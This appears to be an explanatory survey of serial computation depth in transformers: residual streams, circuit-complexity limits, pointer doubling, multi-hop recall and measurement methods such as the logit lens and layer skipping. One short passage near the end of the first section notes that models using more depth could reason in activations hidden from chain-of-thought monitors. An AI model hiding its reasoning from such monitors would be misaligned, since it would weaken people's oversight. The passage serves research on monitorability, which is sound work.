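# How many serial steps transformers use for multi-step reasoning

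## What does it mean for a transformer to compute in serial steps?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers. The network is a stack of layers, and its designers choose the number of layers before training. GPT-3 has 96, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 80. A forward pass is one run through the stack, from the input text to a prediction. Each layer can use the output of the layers below it, so a forward pass can carry out a chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. The number of layers limits how long this chain can be. How close trained models come to that limit is an open question.

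In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave language models incomplete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Completing this sentence requires knowing that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Each retrieval in this chain is a hop, and Lennon, whom the sentence never names, is the bridge entity. The second hop must come after the first because a model can't look up Lennon's spouse until it has identified Lennon.

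### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into a vector called an embedding, a list of numbers that is tens of thousands long in large models. Each layer in turn adds something to this vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use the term "residual stream" for the running total of the embedding and all the layers' additions so far.

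A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text. Its several heads work in parallel, each calculating how much weight to give every earlier position and then bringing over a weighted mix of information from those positions. In the example, attention can bring information about "performer" to the position of "Imagine". The MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately.

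Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out layer $l$ of a modern transformer as follows:

$$a_l = \mathrm{SelfAttention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, a table with one row for each of the $T$ input tokens and $d_{\text{model}}$ columns (the width of the stream). The attention sublayer produces $a_l$, and adding it to the stream gives $\hat{h}_l$. The MLP then produces $m_l$, and adding that gives $h_{l+1}$, which goes on to the next layer. Norm rescales each row to a standard size. The design is called "pre-normalisation" because the rescaling comes before each sublayer. It affects only the copy that the sublayer takes in and leaves the stream itself unchanged. The embeddings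 are in $h_0$. After the last of the $L$ layers, the model normalises $h_L$, multiplies it by an output matrix and converts the resulting scores into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Chaining the equations together gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

The layers' contributions are added together, but each layer's $a_l$ and $m_l$ are functions of $h_l$, which contains what all the earlier layers added. A late term in the sum can therefore depend on an early one, directly or through terms in between, or be almost independent of it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has room for different components to write into separate subspaces (separate sets of directions within the vector), and components that do so need not interact. The same four equations can thus describe a network whose 80 layers form one long chain or one whose layers barely affect one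 another. Which of these a given model resembles depends on its training and can only be determined by experiments on the trained model.

### Where information can travel

Within one forward pass, information moves up the stack when a layer adds to the stream, and forward through the text when attention at one position draws on an earlier one. Attention in these models never draws on later positions, so "Imagine" can receive information from "performer" but not the reverse. Attention in layer $l$ also works only on the streams as they enter layer $l$. If Lennon's name first appears in the output of layer 60, only layers 61 and above can use it, at that position or any later one.

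Moving a result to another position therefore adds no serial steps, since the result arrives at the same layer it had already reached. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that information passes through at most $L$ layers in a forward pass, however long the text, and that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. Recurrent networks, an older design, instead pass information from one position to the next within a single layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) shows that the longest chain of steps in these networks grows with both the length of the text and the number of layers.

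When a transformer chooses its next token, that token joins the input, receives an embedding and enters at the first layer. This is the only path from later layers back to earlier ones, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes. A model that writes a hundred tokens makes a hundred forward passes in a row, and each can use what the previous ones wrote. A token carries much less information than the residual stream, because it is a single choice from a fixed vocabulary while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers. Csordás and colleagues count this restriction among the drawbacks of reasoning in text, but they also see a benefit in it, because rounding an intermediate result to a definite word removes noise.

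Chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For the example, it might read "John Lennon performed Imagine, and his spouse was". Lennon's name is then in the text, so the second hop can start at the first layer and use every layer of the model. Korbak and colleagues compare CoT to working memory, a place to keep intermediate results for later use. In a no-CoT test, the model must answer immediately, so both hops have to fit into one forward pass. If the model finds the answer by first retrieving Lennon, the layers that retrieve him must come before the layers that retrieve his spouse.

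### Serial and parallel work

Some tasks need many operations but few of them in sequence. For example, one person adding 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 with a running total performs seven additions, and each one after the first needs the previous result. Four people can split the list into pairs and get 4, 5, 14 and 8 in the first round, 9 and 22 in the second, and 31 in the third. They also perform seven additions, but the longest chain of dependent additions is three instead of seven. For $n$ numbers, the pairing method takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up, so a thousand numbers need ten rounds.

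Suppose a table has the entries 2→7, 7→4 and 4→9, and the task is to start at 2 and look up three times, using each answer as the next key. The answers are 7, 4 and 9. Extra people are little help here, because nobody knows the second key until the first lookup is done. They could save one round by working out in advance where two lookups lead from every possible key. That takes very little work for a table of ten entries, but for a store of millions of facts it would take far more work than the lookups it saves.

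Computer scientists call the total number of operations in a computation its work, and the length of its longest chain of dependent operations its depth or span. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. A batch of easy puzzles may take as much work as one hard puzzle, but adding processors speeds up only the easy batch. The paper calls problems like the easy batch "wide" and problems like the hard puzzle "deep". It also cautions that a problem that is deep in general may have many instances that a parallel method solves, or solves well enough for practical use.

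Transformers suit wide problems because all positions in a prompt, and all heads in a layer, compute at the same time. The sentence about "Imagine" is a small deep problem that takes two lookups in sequence.

### Available, required and used depth

Depth can refer to three things. Available depth is the longest chain of dependent steps that the architecture allows in one forward pass. Required depth is the shortest chain of dependent steps with which any algorithm can solve the task, given a realistic amount of parallel work. Used depth is the longest chain of dependent steps that a trained model carries out on a given input.

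Each of these needs a unit, and it isn't always clear what counts as one layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalisation is a layer of its own, and whether an attention layer should count as deeper than a simple linear one. They instead count elementary operations, such as one addition or one multiplication. The choice of unit changes the number of steps. For example, an attention head can combine information from eight positions at once, so a sum that takes three rounds of pairwise addition may fit inside a single layer. The natural unit for questions about facts is the hop, and one hop may take many layers.

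Used depth can never exceed available depth. It can be less than the required depth on a particular input even when the model answers correctly, because the model may have memorised a direct link between "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" and skipped Lennon. This shortcut works only for pairs the model has memorised. Because a model can take such shortcuts, a correct answer is weak evidence about how many steps the model took.

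Used depth can also fall far below the number of layers, even when every layer contributes. Imagine an 80-layer model that completes the sentence like this (the layer numbers are invented):

| Layers | What they accomplish |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Combine "performer" and "Imagine" at the position of "Imagine" |
| 11–30 | Retrieve Lennon at that position |
| 31–40 | Bring Lennon to the final position, "is" |
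| 41–65 | Retrieve Yoko Ono |
| 66–80 | Raise the probability of "Yoko" above that of its competitors |

Suppose that each of the 20 layers in the second row supplies part of the evidence for Lennon, and that none of them depends on the output of the other 19. The 20 layers then make up one serial step. If one were removed, the others would still produce much the same output, just as the sum of the first two numbers in the list above does not depend on the sum of the next two. If the same holds in the other rows, the longest dependent chain has five steps, although the signal passes through 80 layers.

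Every layer in this model depends to some degree on every layer below it, because all layers read from the same stream and even a tiny change in one layer affects those above it. Used depth concerns only the dependencies that matter to the result. To decide which ones matter, researchers need an experiment and a threshold, and they can reasonably differ on both.

### Two pictures of what the layers do

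Csordás and colleagues ask whether deeper models combine earlier results into computations that a shallower model could not perform, or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

In the first picture, layers are successive stages. Early layers compute simple features of the text, later layers build on them, and additional layers make new kinds of result possible. Elhage and colleagues found a clear case of this in transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, a mechanism they named the induction head. If a text contains "Yoko Ono" and later "Yoko" again, a head in the first layer marks "Ono" with the information that "Yoko" preceded it. A head in the second layer then uses that mark to find "Ono" and predict it again. The second head depends on the first one's output, and the mechanism appeared only in models with at least two attention layers. This shows that training can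 produce dependent steps, but not how long the chains of steps become in large models.

On the second picture, layers make many small and nearly independent adjustments to a prediction, and adding layers makes it more accurate, much as averaging more measurements does. This resembles an older account of residual networks as collections of short paths. Csordás and colleagues review earlier experiments that support this picture, in which models kept working after researchers skipped layers in the middle of the stack or swapped neighbouring ones. One group removed half of the layers with little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Performance in mathematics did suffer, as the first picture would lead us to expect for tasks that build on intermediate results.

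*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) calls the first picture compositional assembly and the second ensemble averaging. It also describes an intermediate account, procedural assembly, in which the layers trace a smooth path in small steps. These steps depend on one another, but a deeper network only follows the same path more finely. To compare the accounts, Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia-410m, a small open model, on ordinary web text. The first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle. Most layers in between turned it by similar small amounts, and 99.6% of tokens followed this even pattern. In Pythia models with more layers, the average turn in the middle shrank roughly in proportion. If the extra layers had added new stages on top of the old ones, the early layers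 should have looked alike in shallow and deep models. Neighbouring layers also pushed the stream in largely unrelated directions, which counts against a smooth path. Liu and colleagues did not consider this last observation decisive, and they concluded that most layers resemble an ensemble only after further experiments with toy networks.

The measurements describe typical behaviour on typical text, where predicting the next word seldom takes two hops. The change that writes "Lennon" into the stream may be small compared with everything else there, but the whole answer may still depend on it. Both pictures can be true of the same network, as in the invented model above, which has five successive stages, each made up of many parallel adjustments. The disagreement is about how many stages there are, and whether their number rises when a model gets more layers or a harder problem.

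If used depth is small, a model can take only a few dependent steps without writing, so longer reasoning has to pass through text that people and automated monitors can inspect. If models use much more of their available depth, or learn to, they can do longer reasoning in their activations, where reading the text won't reveal it.

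## How many dependent steps can a fixed number of layers perform in principle?

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a transformer can take in one forward pass, but results from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory or parallel work they require, show that a few layers can do the work of many consecutive steps when those steps can be rearranged into parallel ones. Complexity theory also shows that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, any fixed number of layers becomes too few for some problems as their inputs get longer.

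### Circuit depth and the class TC⁰

Theorists study these limits by comparing transformers to circuits. A circuit is a network of gates such as AND, OR and NOT, whose wires run from the inputs through the gates to an output and never loop back. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if every gate has its own processor, the circuit finishes in a time proportional to its depth. Size needs a limit too, because an enormous circuit could store the right output for every possible input.

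A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for every length $n$ requires a family of circuits, one for each $n$. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such a family can solve with a depth that stays fixed as $n$ grows and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial such as $n^3$. These circuits use threshold gates, which take any number of bits and test whether at least, or at most, $k$ of them are ones. Given 110011, a gate that tests for at most three ones outputs 0 because there are four. A threshold gate can take the whole input at once, much as an attention head can draw on every earlier position.

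Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single forward pass. They assume "log precision", where each number inside the network has on the order of $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. That is enough to identify any position in the text, but not to store a long text in one vector. Under this assumption, a threshold circuit of constant depth can compute a whole layer, including attention's weighted sum over all positions. A stack of $L$ layers needs $L$ times that depth, which is still constant because $L$ doesn't grow with the text.

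The result depends only slightly on numerical precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) arrives at the same class even for levels of precision far beyond what is practical. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) find that transformers using numbers with a constant number of bits fall into AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers fast to train, and speculate that any equally parallelizable architecture will have similar limits.

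### Problems that are probably out of reach

Transformers can't solve problems outside TC⁰ in one pass, but the theory relies on conjecture about which problems those are. The class NC¹ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with at most two inputs per gate and depth that grows at most as $\log n$. NC¹ includes all of TC⁰, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger, but nobody has proved it.

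If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, tracking a long series of shuffles is a problem that separates them. Five cups stand in a row, and the input lists $n$ rearrangements, each equivalent to an even number of swaps. The task is to find the final order. There are 60 such rearrangements, which form the group $A_5$, and the task is the "word problem" of this group. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, no log-precision transformer with fixed depth and a width polynomial in $n$ can track these shuffles at every length.

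Merrill and Sabharwal list more problems, most of them harder. The table adds the conjecture each one depends on. L is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$, P is the class it can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time.

| Problem | What it asks | Out of reach if |
|---|---|---|
| Word problem of $A_5$ | The final order after a series of shuffles | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
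| Graph connectivity | Whether a path joins two points in a network | TC⁰ ≠ L |
| Linear equalities | An $x$ for which $Ax = b$ | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Horn satisfiability | Whether a set of if-then rules is consistent | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Propositional satisfiability | Whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true | TC⁰ ≠ NP |

Each class in the sequence TC⁰, NC¹, L, P, NP contains the one before it, so if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the other conjectures in the table are also true.

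Merrill and Sabharwal caution that these limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs and mostly to exact solutions. A transformer might solve all short cases, or nearly all cases, of a problem outside TC⁰. He et al. therefore distinguish problems that shallow circuits get wrong on some inputs from harder problems, where they do no better than guessing on typical inputs. The word problem of $A_5$ is one of the harder problems, and a guess has a 1 in 60 chance of being right. This claim also assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, since otherwise a shallow circuit would solve the problem on every input.

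He and colleagues also trained small transformers on word problems without a chain of thought. Accuracy was high on short sequences but collapsed when sequences were too long for the model to track in one pass. Models with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences.

### Eight lookups in four rounds

If each layer could perform only one step of a task, following a chain of eight lookups would take at least eight layers. Whether the chain actually needs that many depends on where the links are. Suppose the prompt contains the entries 0→4, 1→9, 2→6, 3→8, 4→7, 5→0, 6→3, 7→1, 8→5 and 9→2, and the task is to start at 0 and look up eight times. Done one at a time, the lookups give 4, 7, 1, 9, 2, 6, 3 and 8.

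Pointer doubling, a standard technique in parallel computing, reaches the same answer in four rounds. Every entry keeps a pointer, and all ten entries update their pointers at the same time:

| Entry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: one ahead | 4 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Round 2: two ahead | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
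| Round 3: four ahead | 9 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Round 4: eight ahead | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

In the first round, each entry records its own successor. In each later round, every entry replaces its pointer with the one held by the entry it points to. Entry 0 starts out pointing to 4, and entry 4 points to 7, so after the second round entry 0 points to 7, two steps ahead. Entry 7 now points to 9, two steps ahead of it, so in the third round entry 0 copies that pointer and points to 9, four steps ahead. By then entry 9 points to 8, four steps ahead of it, so in the fourth round entry 0 reaches 8, eight steps ahead.

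After the first lookup, three doublings replace seven more lookups. This saves four rounds but takes more work, with 40 pointer updates in total across the ten entries. Transformers can do this extra work easily because every entry in the prompt has its own position, and attention can copy a pointer from one position to another in a single layer. Entries in the example can read in both directions, but a language model's attention only looks back. For the method to work in a language model, the links must lead backwards through the text, or the model needs later positions from which it can read the whole list.

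### Logarithmic depth for chains in the prompt

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* that transformers can use this method. Their task repeats the step that an induction head performs once. The string "baebcabebdea" ends in "a", and the previous "a" is followed by "b", so the first hop leads to that "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the second hop gives "c". Attention can follow each hop because it leads backwards.

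A transformer can solve the task for $k$ hops, as Sanford and colleagues show, with

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. It needs only one attention head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with $k$. The first two layers act as an induction head and complete one hop at every position. Every further layer doubles the distance. If $k$ isn't a power of two, each position also carries a second pointer and moves it only in some of the layers, so that six hops, for example, are a jump of two and a jump of four. Eight hops take five layers and a thousand hops take eleven.

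Sanford and colleagues argue that transformers can't solve the $k$-hop task with far fewer than $\log k$ layers. Their argument relies on a conjecture about networks of computers that exchange messages in rounds and each have too little memory for the whole input. The conjecture says that such computers need on the order of $\log N$ rounds to tell one ring of $N$ points from two rings of $N/2$ points. Sanford and colleagues show that the computers could simulate an $L$-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to $L$. If a transformer solved the $k$-hop task with far fewer than $\log k$ layers, the computers could simulate it to distinguish the rings in fewer rounds than the conjecture allows. The argument covers only transformers whose width times number of heads grows more slowly than $k$, and only chains that get longer as the text does. A sufficiently wide transformer might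 need fewer layers.

Training can find the logarithmic solution. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on 100-token texts made from four symbols, with up to 16 hops. Models with four layers did well up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers in the proof. The models had at most five million parameters and were trained only on this task, so the experiment doesn't establish that a general language model learns to double pointers.

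### Parallel shortcuts for tracking a state

Doubling also helps with tasks that look even more sequential. Liu, Ash and colleagues study automata, machines with a finite number of states that read a sequence of symbols and update their state after each one:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after symbol $\sigma_t$, and $\delta$ is the rule for updating it. For example, a light switch is an automaton with two states, on and off, and two symbols, "toggle" and "leave". Applying the rule one symbol at a time takes $T$ dependent steps for $T$ symbols.

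A transformer can instead treat each symbol as a function that maps each old state to a new one. It can combine the functions for neighbouring symbols without knowing the state at that point, then keep combining the results in pairs, just as four people can add eight numbers in three rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate every finite automaton this way, with a depth proportional to $\log T$ and a width that depends on the number of states. Shuffling the five cups can be modelled as a finite automaton, so a thousand shuffles take about ten rounds of pairing.

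Many automata need even fewer layers. One layer is enough for the light switch, because attention can count the toggles and the MLP can check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues use a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to break automata into counters and simple memory units. If an automaton doesn't contain a group such as $A_5$, a transformer can simulate it at a depth that doesn't depend on $T$, although it may need to be very wide.

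Liu and colleagues call these solutions "shortcuts". A shortcut of this kind can be a correct algorithm for every input, unlike a memorised link between "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono". In training, transformers with at most 16 layers learned to track 19 automata over 100 symbols, and the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy for each, including $A_5$. But accuracy fell on longer sequences. It also fell on the light-switch task when toggles were more or less common than in training, perhaps because the models had learned to tell odd from even only for the counts they had seen. A model can therefore score highly on familiar inputs by using a parallel method that works only in a limited range.

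*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can recognise every regular language and solve graph connectivity if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers is enough for either task at every input length. In the paper's experiments, the depth that transformers needed to learn regular languages closely matched the theory. Because the required depth grows logarithmically, adding a fixed number of layers doubles the length of input a model can handle. A transformer of moderate depth may therefore handle very long inputs, even for a problem it can't solve at every length.

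### Facts stored in the weights

Pointer doubling works because the prompt supplies every link at once. Each entry has its own position, so the model can follow links from all of them in parallel before determining which ones matter. Chains of remembered facts should lack this advantage, although this is an inference from how the method works, and none of the theorems above states it. A question about "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" has no position for Lennon or any other performer. To save a step by doubling, the model would have to retrieve the spouse of every possible performer in advance, which is impractical for a large store of facts. Such chains should therefore need roughly one retrieval after another, unless the model has memorised a direct link that skips the intermediate step or the first hop has so few possible results that the model can pursue them all in parallel.

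Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this view in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on facts about 500 invented people and on questions with up to four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" To see where the four-hop model used each intermediate person, they replaced the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, with the stream from a question that differed in that person. Replacing the first person mattered most in the first layer, and replacing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers. The model used the remaining people in later layers, as one would expect if it looked them up in sequence.

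Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With $p$ bits of precision, width $d$ and $H$ attention heads per layer, a transformer that answers $k$-hop questions needs at least

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers for some sets of relations. In these questions the relations come before the name, so the earlier positions must summarise the whole chain of relations without knowing where it starts. For some relations, the summary contains more information than attention can pass on in a few layers. The proof assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the name in the question.

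This bound grows in proportion to $k$, much faster than the logarithmic bound for chains in the prompt, but its constant is tiny. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and 12 heads, and with 16-bit numbers the denominator is about 1.2 million. The formula would therefore require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The case that real models perform one hop after another depends much more on experiments than on this theorem.

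### What growing inputs leave open about one model

Most of these results are asymptotic, meaning they describe how requirements grow as the input gets longer, whereas a real model has a fixed size and a maximum input length. The TC⁰ bound is the same for a transformer with two layers and one with 80, because both numbers are constants. *It's not that deep! (or is it?)* (2024), a seminar handout, explains that a sharper result is hard to get because a proof that extra layers always let log-precision transformers solve more problems would settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹, one of the main open questions about circuits.

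Asymptotic statements also leave out constant factors. "On the order of $\log k$" could mean one layer or twenty for each doubling of $k$, so an 80-layer model could handle 80 doublings or only four. The exact formula for the $k$-hop task avoids this problem, but it applies to a network whose weights theorists chose for that task alone. A proof that such weights exist doesn't guarantee that training on ordinary text will find them. It also doesn't show how many layers a language model could devote to the task while doing everything else that text requires.

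For a particular model, one can instead count elementary operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this for Google's Gemma 3 models and found upper bounds in the thousands. These bounds cap the number of serial steps a model can perform, but they don't show how many it actually uses.

### How written steps extend the limit

The TC⁰ theorem covers a single forward pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude models that read their own earlier output. They examined such models in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The added power depends on how many steps the model may write. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), log-precision transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P. They can therefore solve linear equalities and Horn satisfiability, but not propositional satisfiability unless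 P equals NP.

Li and colleagues show that a transformer of constant depth and constant-bit precision that writes $T$ steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with $T$ gates can solve, provided its width may grow as $\log n$. The model can write the value of one gate per token, looking up each gate's inputs among the tokens it has already written. The $T$ gates may form a single chain, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the text the model writes, although the number of layers stays the same. In Li and colleagues' experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as combining permutations and repeated squaring. The improvement was greatest for models with few layers.

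The chain has to grow with the input to have this effect. He and colleagues prove that a constant number of forward passes is still equivalent to a shallow circuit, so a transformer that writes ten tokens regardless of input length stays inside TC⁰. When they trained small models on the word problem with chains of different lengths, only those that wrote one step for each of the $n$ elements solved it.

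Written steps can also be a poor substitute for layers. Sanford and colleagues show that a single-layer transformer needs at least $k$ written tokens for the $k$-hop task unless it is very wide. A transformer with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers needs none, because it can repeatedly double the number of hops each pointer spans, whereas the single-layer model has to write out the chain hop by hop. They leave open how transformers with more than one layer compare when they can also write intermediate tokens.

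## How can one measure the number of dependent steps a forward pass uses?

Complexity theory bounds what a forward pass can compute, but it doesn't determine how many dependent steps a trained model takes on a particular question. Researchers estimate that number indirectly, from the model's answers, from recordings of its residual stream, and from what changes when they intervene during a run.

### Adding hops to a question

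The simplest test is to ask a model questions with more and more hops, without chain of thought, and measure its accuracy at each number of hops using only its answers. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) does this with family stories of two to ten hops. In one two-hop story, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The model must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Every answer is a single token, so the model has to produce it in one forward pass.

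A model with high accuracy at $k$ hops can find the answer without writing out its reasoning, but it may have used fewer than $k$ dependent steps. In the family stories, every link is in the prompt, so a model could combine neighbouring relations in pairs and finish eight hops in three rounds. Some hops also require almost no work. For example, Curth and colleagues note that adding a sibling to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged.

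Biran and colleagues deleted parts of each question to screen out memorised shortcuts. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is", they discarded the question for that model.

A fall in accuracy may also have causes other than a shortage of layers. If each hop independently succeeds 80% of the time, a five-hop chain succeeds only 33% of the time, even in a model with enough layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes second-hop failures on unfamiliar questions to a mismatch between the layers where a model represents information and the layers where it reasons with it.

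A model can also lose a correct answer in its last layers. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, Curth and colleagues could read the correct answer from intermediate layers for up to half of the ten-hop stories. At the final layer, accuracy was only 10%, and the top prediction was often a row of underscores. The researchers suspect that this happened because the model was trained with a different prompt format.

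### Two networks that look the same from outside

Recording a model's internal states may not be enough to count its dependent steps either, as two small invented networks show. Each has three layers and a residual stream of two numbers, a copy of the input and a running total, which both start at 3. Layers can change only the total, and there is no normalisation.

In the chain network, every layer reads the total and adds the same amount again, doubling it. In the additive network, every layer reads only the copy of the input. Layer 1 adds the input once, layer 2 adds twice the input, and layer 3 adds four times the input. Both networks multiply any input by eight. To compare them, one can run each network normally and then again without layer 1:

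| | Chain network | Additive network |
|---|---|---|
| Total after layers 1, 2 and 3, normal run | 6, 12, 24 | 6, 12, 24 |
| Total after layers 1, 2 and 3, layer 1 skipped | 3, 6, 12 | 3, 9, 21 |
| Added by layers 2 and 3, normal run | 6, 12 | 6, 12 |
| Added by layers 2 and 3, layer 1 skipped | 3, 6 | 6, 12 |
| Relative change in what layers 2 and 3 add | 50%, 50% | 0%, 0% |

The two networks have identical streams after every layer, for every input, so no method that only reads the streams can tell them apart. Skipping layer 1 can, because layers 2 and 3 of the chain network then add half as much as before, while those of the additive network add the same amount. The chain network has a used depth of three and the additive network a used depth of one. The task requires only one step, since a single layer could add seven times the input.

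### Reading intermediate results from the stream

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers added nothing. At layer $l$ and the last position $T$, it gives the distribution

$$\tilde{p}_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l[T])\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix. If "Lennon" gets a high probability at layer 30 and "Yoko" at layer 60, this suggests that the model found them in that order. In the example above, the lens would read 6, 12 and 24 from both networks. These look like the successive results of a chain, but in the additive network no layer uses them.

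The lens can also miss information that the stream holds in a form unlike the model's output. The tuned lens, a variant, trains a small correction for each layer to predict the model's final output. Curth and colleagues preferred the untrained version because they wanted to know how close each state was to one the model could decode directly into the answer.

A trained probe is a separate classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, trained probes on what each layer adds to the stream, $\Delta_l = a_l + m_l$:

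$$p(y \mid \Delta_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_l \Delta_l + b_l)$$

The label $y$ was an abstract pattern such as ABBA, which fits both "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". Each probe was trained on one vocabulary and tested on another that shared no words with it, so a probe could not succeed by recognising particular words. A successful probe shows that the information is present in what the layer adds. But the probe is trained separately from the model, so it may pick out information that the model never uses.

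*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a general framework for inserting a hidden state from one run into another, with the logit lens as a special case. Biran and colleagues used the framework to look for bridge entities. They recorded the state at "Imagine" and inserted it in place of an "x" at the end of a prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model then describes John Lennon, the state contained enough information for the model itself to identify him. This can work in early layers where the logit lens doesn't yet show the name.

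Their criterion was generous. They inserted each recorded state at every layer, generated three continuations per layer, and counted a success if any continuation named the bridge entity. In a 40-layer model, each state had about 120 chances to succeed.

Reliably decoding an intermediate result from a layer doesn't show that later layers use it. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity for 46% of the questions the model answered correctly and 46% of those it answered wrongly.

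### Skipping a layer

To find out whether later layers depend on an earlier one, researchers can remove the earlier layer's contribution. Csordás and colleagues first run a prompt normally and record the stream $h_l$ at every layer. They then run it again without layer $s$ by setting $\bar{h}_{s+1} := \bar{h}_s$, where the bar marks the altered run. For each later layer $l$, they calculate the relative change in what it adds:

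$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar{h}_{l+1}-\bar{h}_l)\rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert_2}$$

The last row of the table uses this calculation. Csordás and colleagues take the largest value over all positions and several prompts, because a model may need some of its deeper computations only rarely. The drawback is that a single unusual token can determine the result.

They separately measure the change in the output probabilities, $\lVert y-\bar{y}\rVert_2$. A layer can affect the output even if it doesn't build on the layers just before it and no later layer builds on it. In the additive network, skipping layer 3 halves the output from 24 to 12, a bigger change than skipping layer 1 or 2, yet layer 3 uses nothing that those layers added. Csordás and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where layers affect the output strongly but one another only a little.

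A second version measures only effects on future tokens. Csordás and colleagues choose a position $t_s$, skip the layer at that position and all earlier positions, and apply the same formula only to later positions. A large change shows that later positions use the layer's output. A small change doesn't rule out a chain, because the model may complete a second hop at the last position of the question, just before it answers. The layers that do this can be essential to the answer without affecting any later position.

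Skipping has further weaknesses:

- The altered run puts the model in states it never encountered in training, so a later layer may change its output because its input is abnormal.
- Removing a large contribution changes the overall size of the stream. After normalisation, later layers receive everything else at a different scale, and their output may change even if they don't use the missing result.
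- If several layers supply the same result, removing just one may have little effect although later layers depend on the group.

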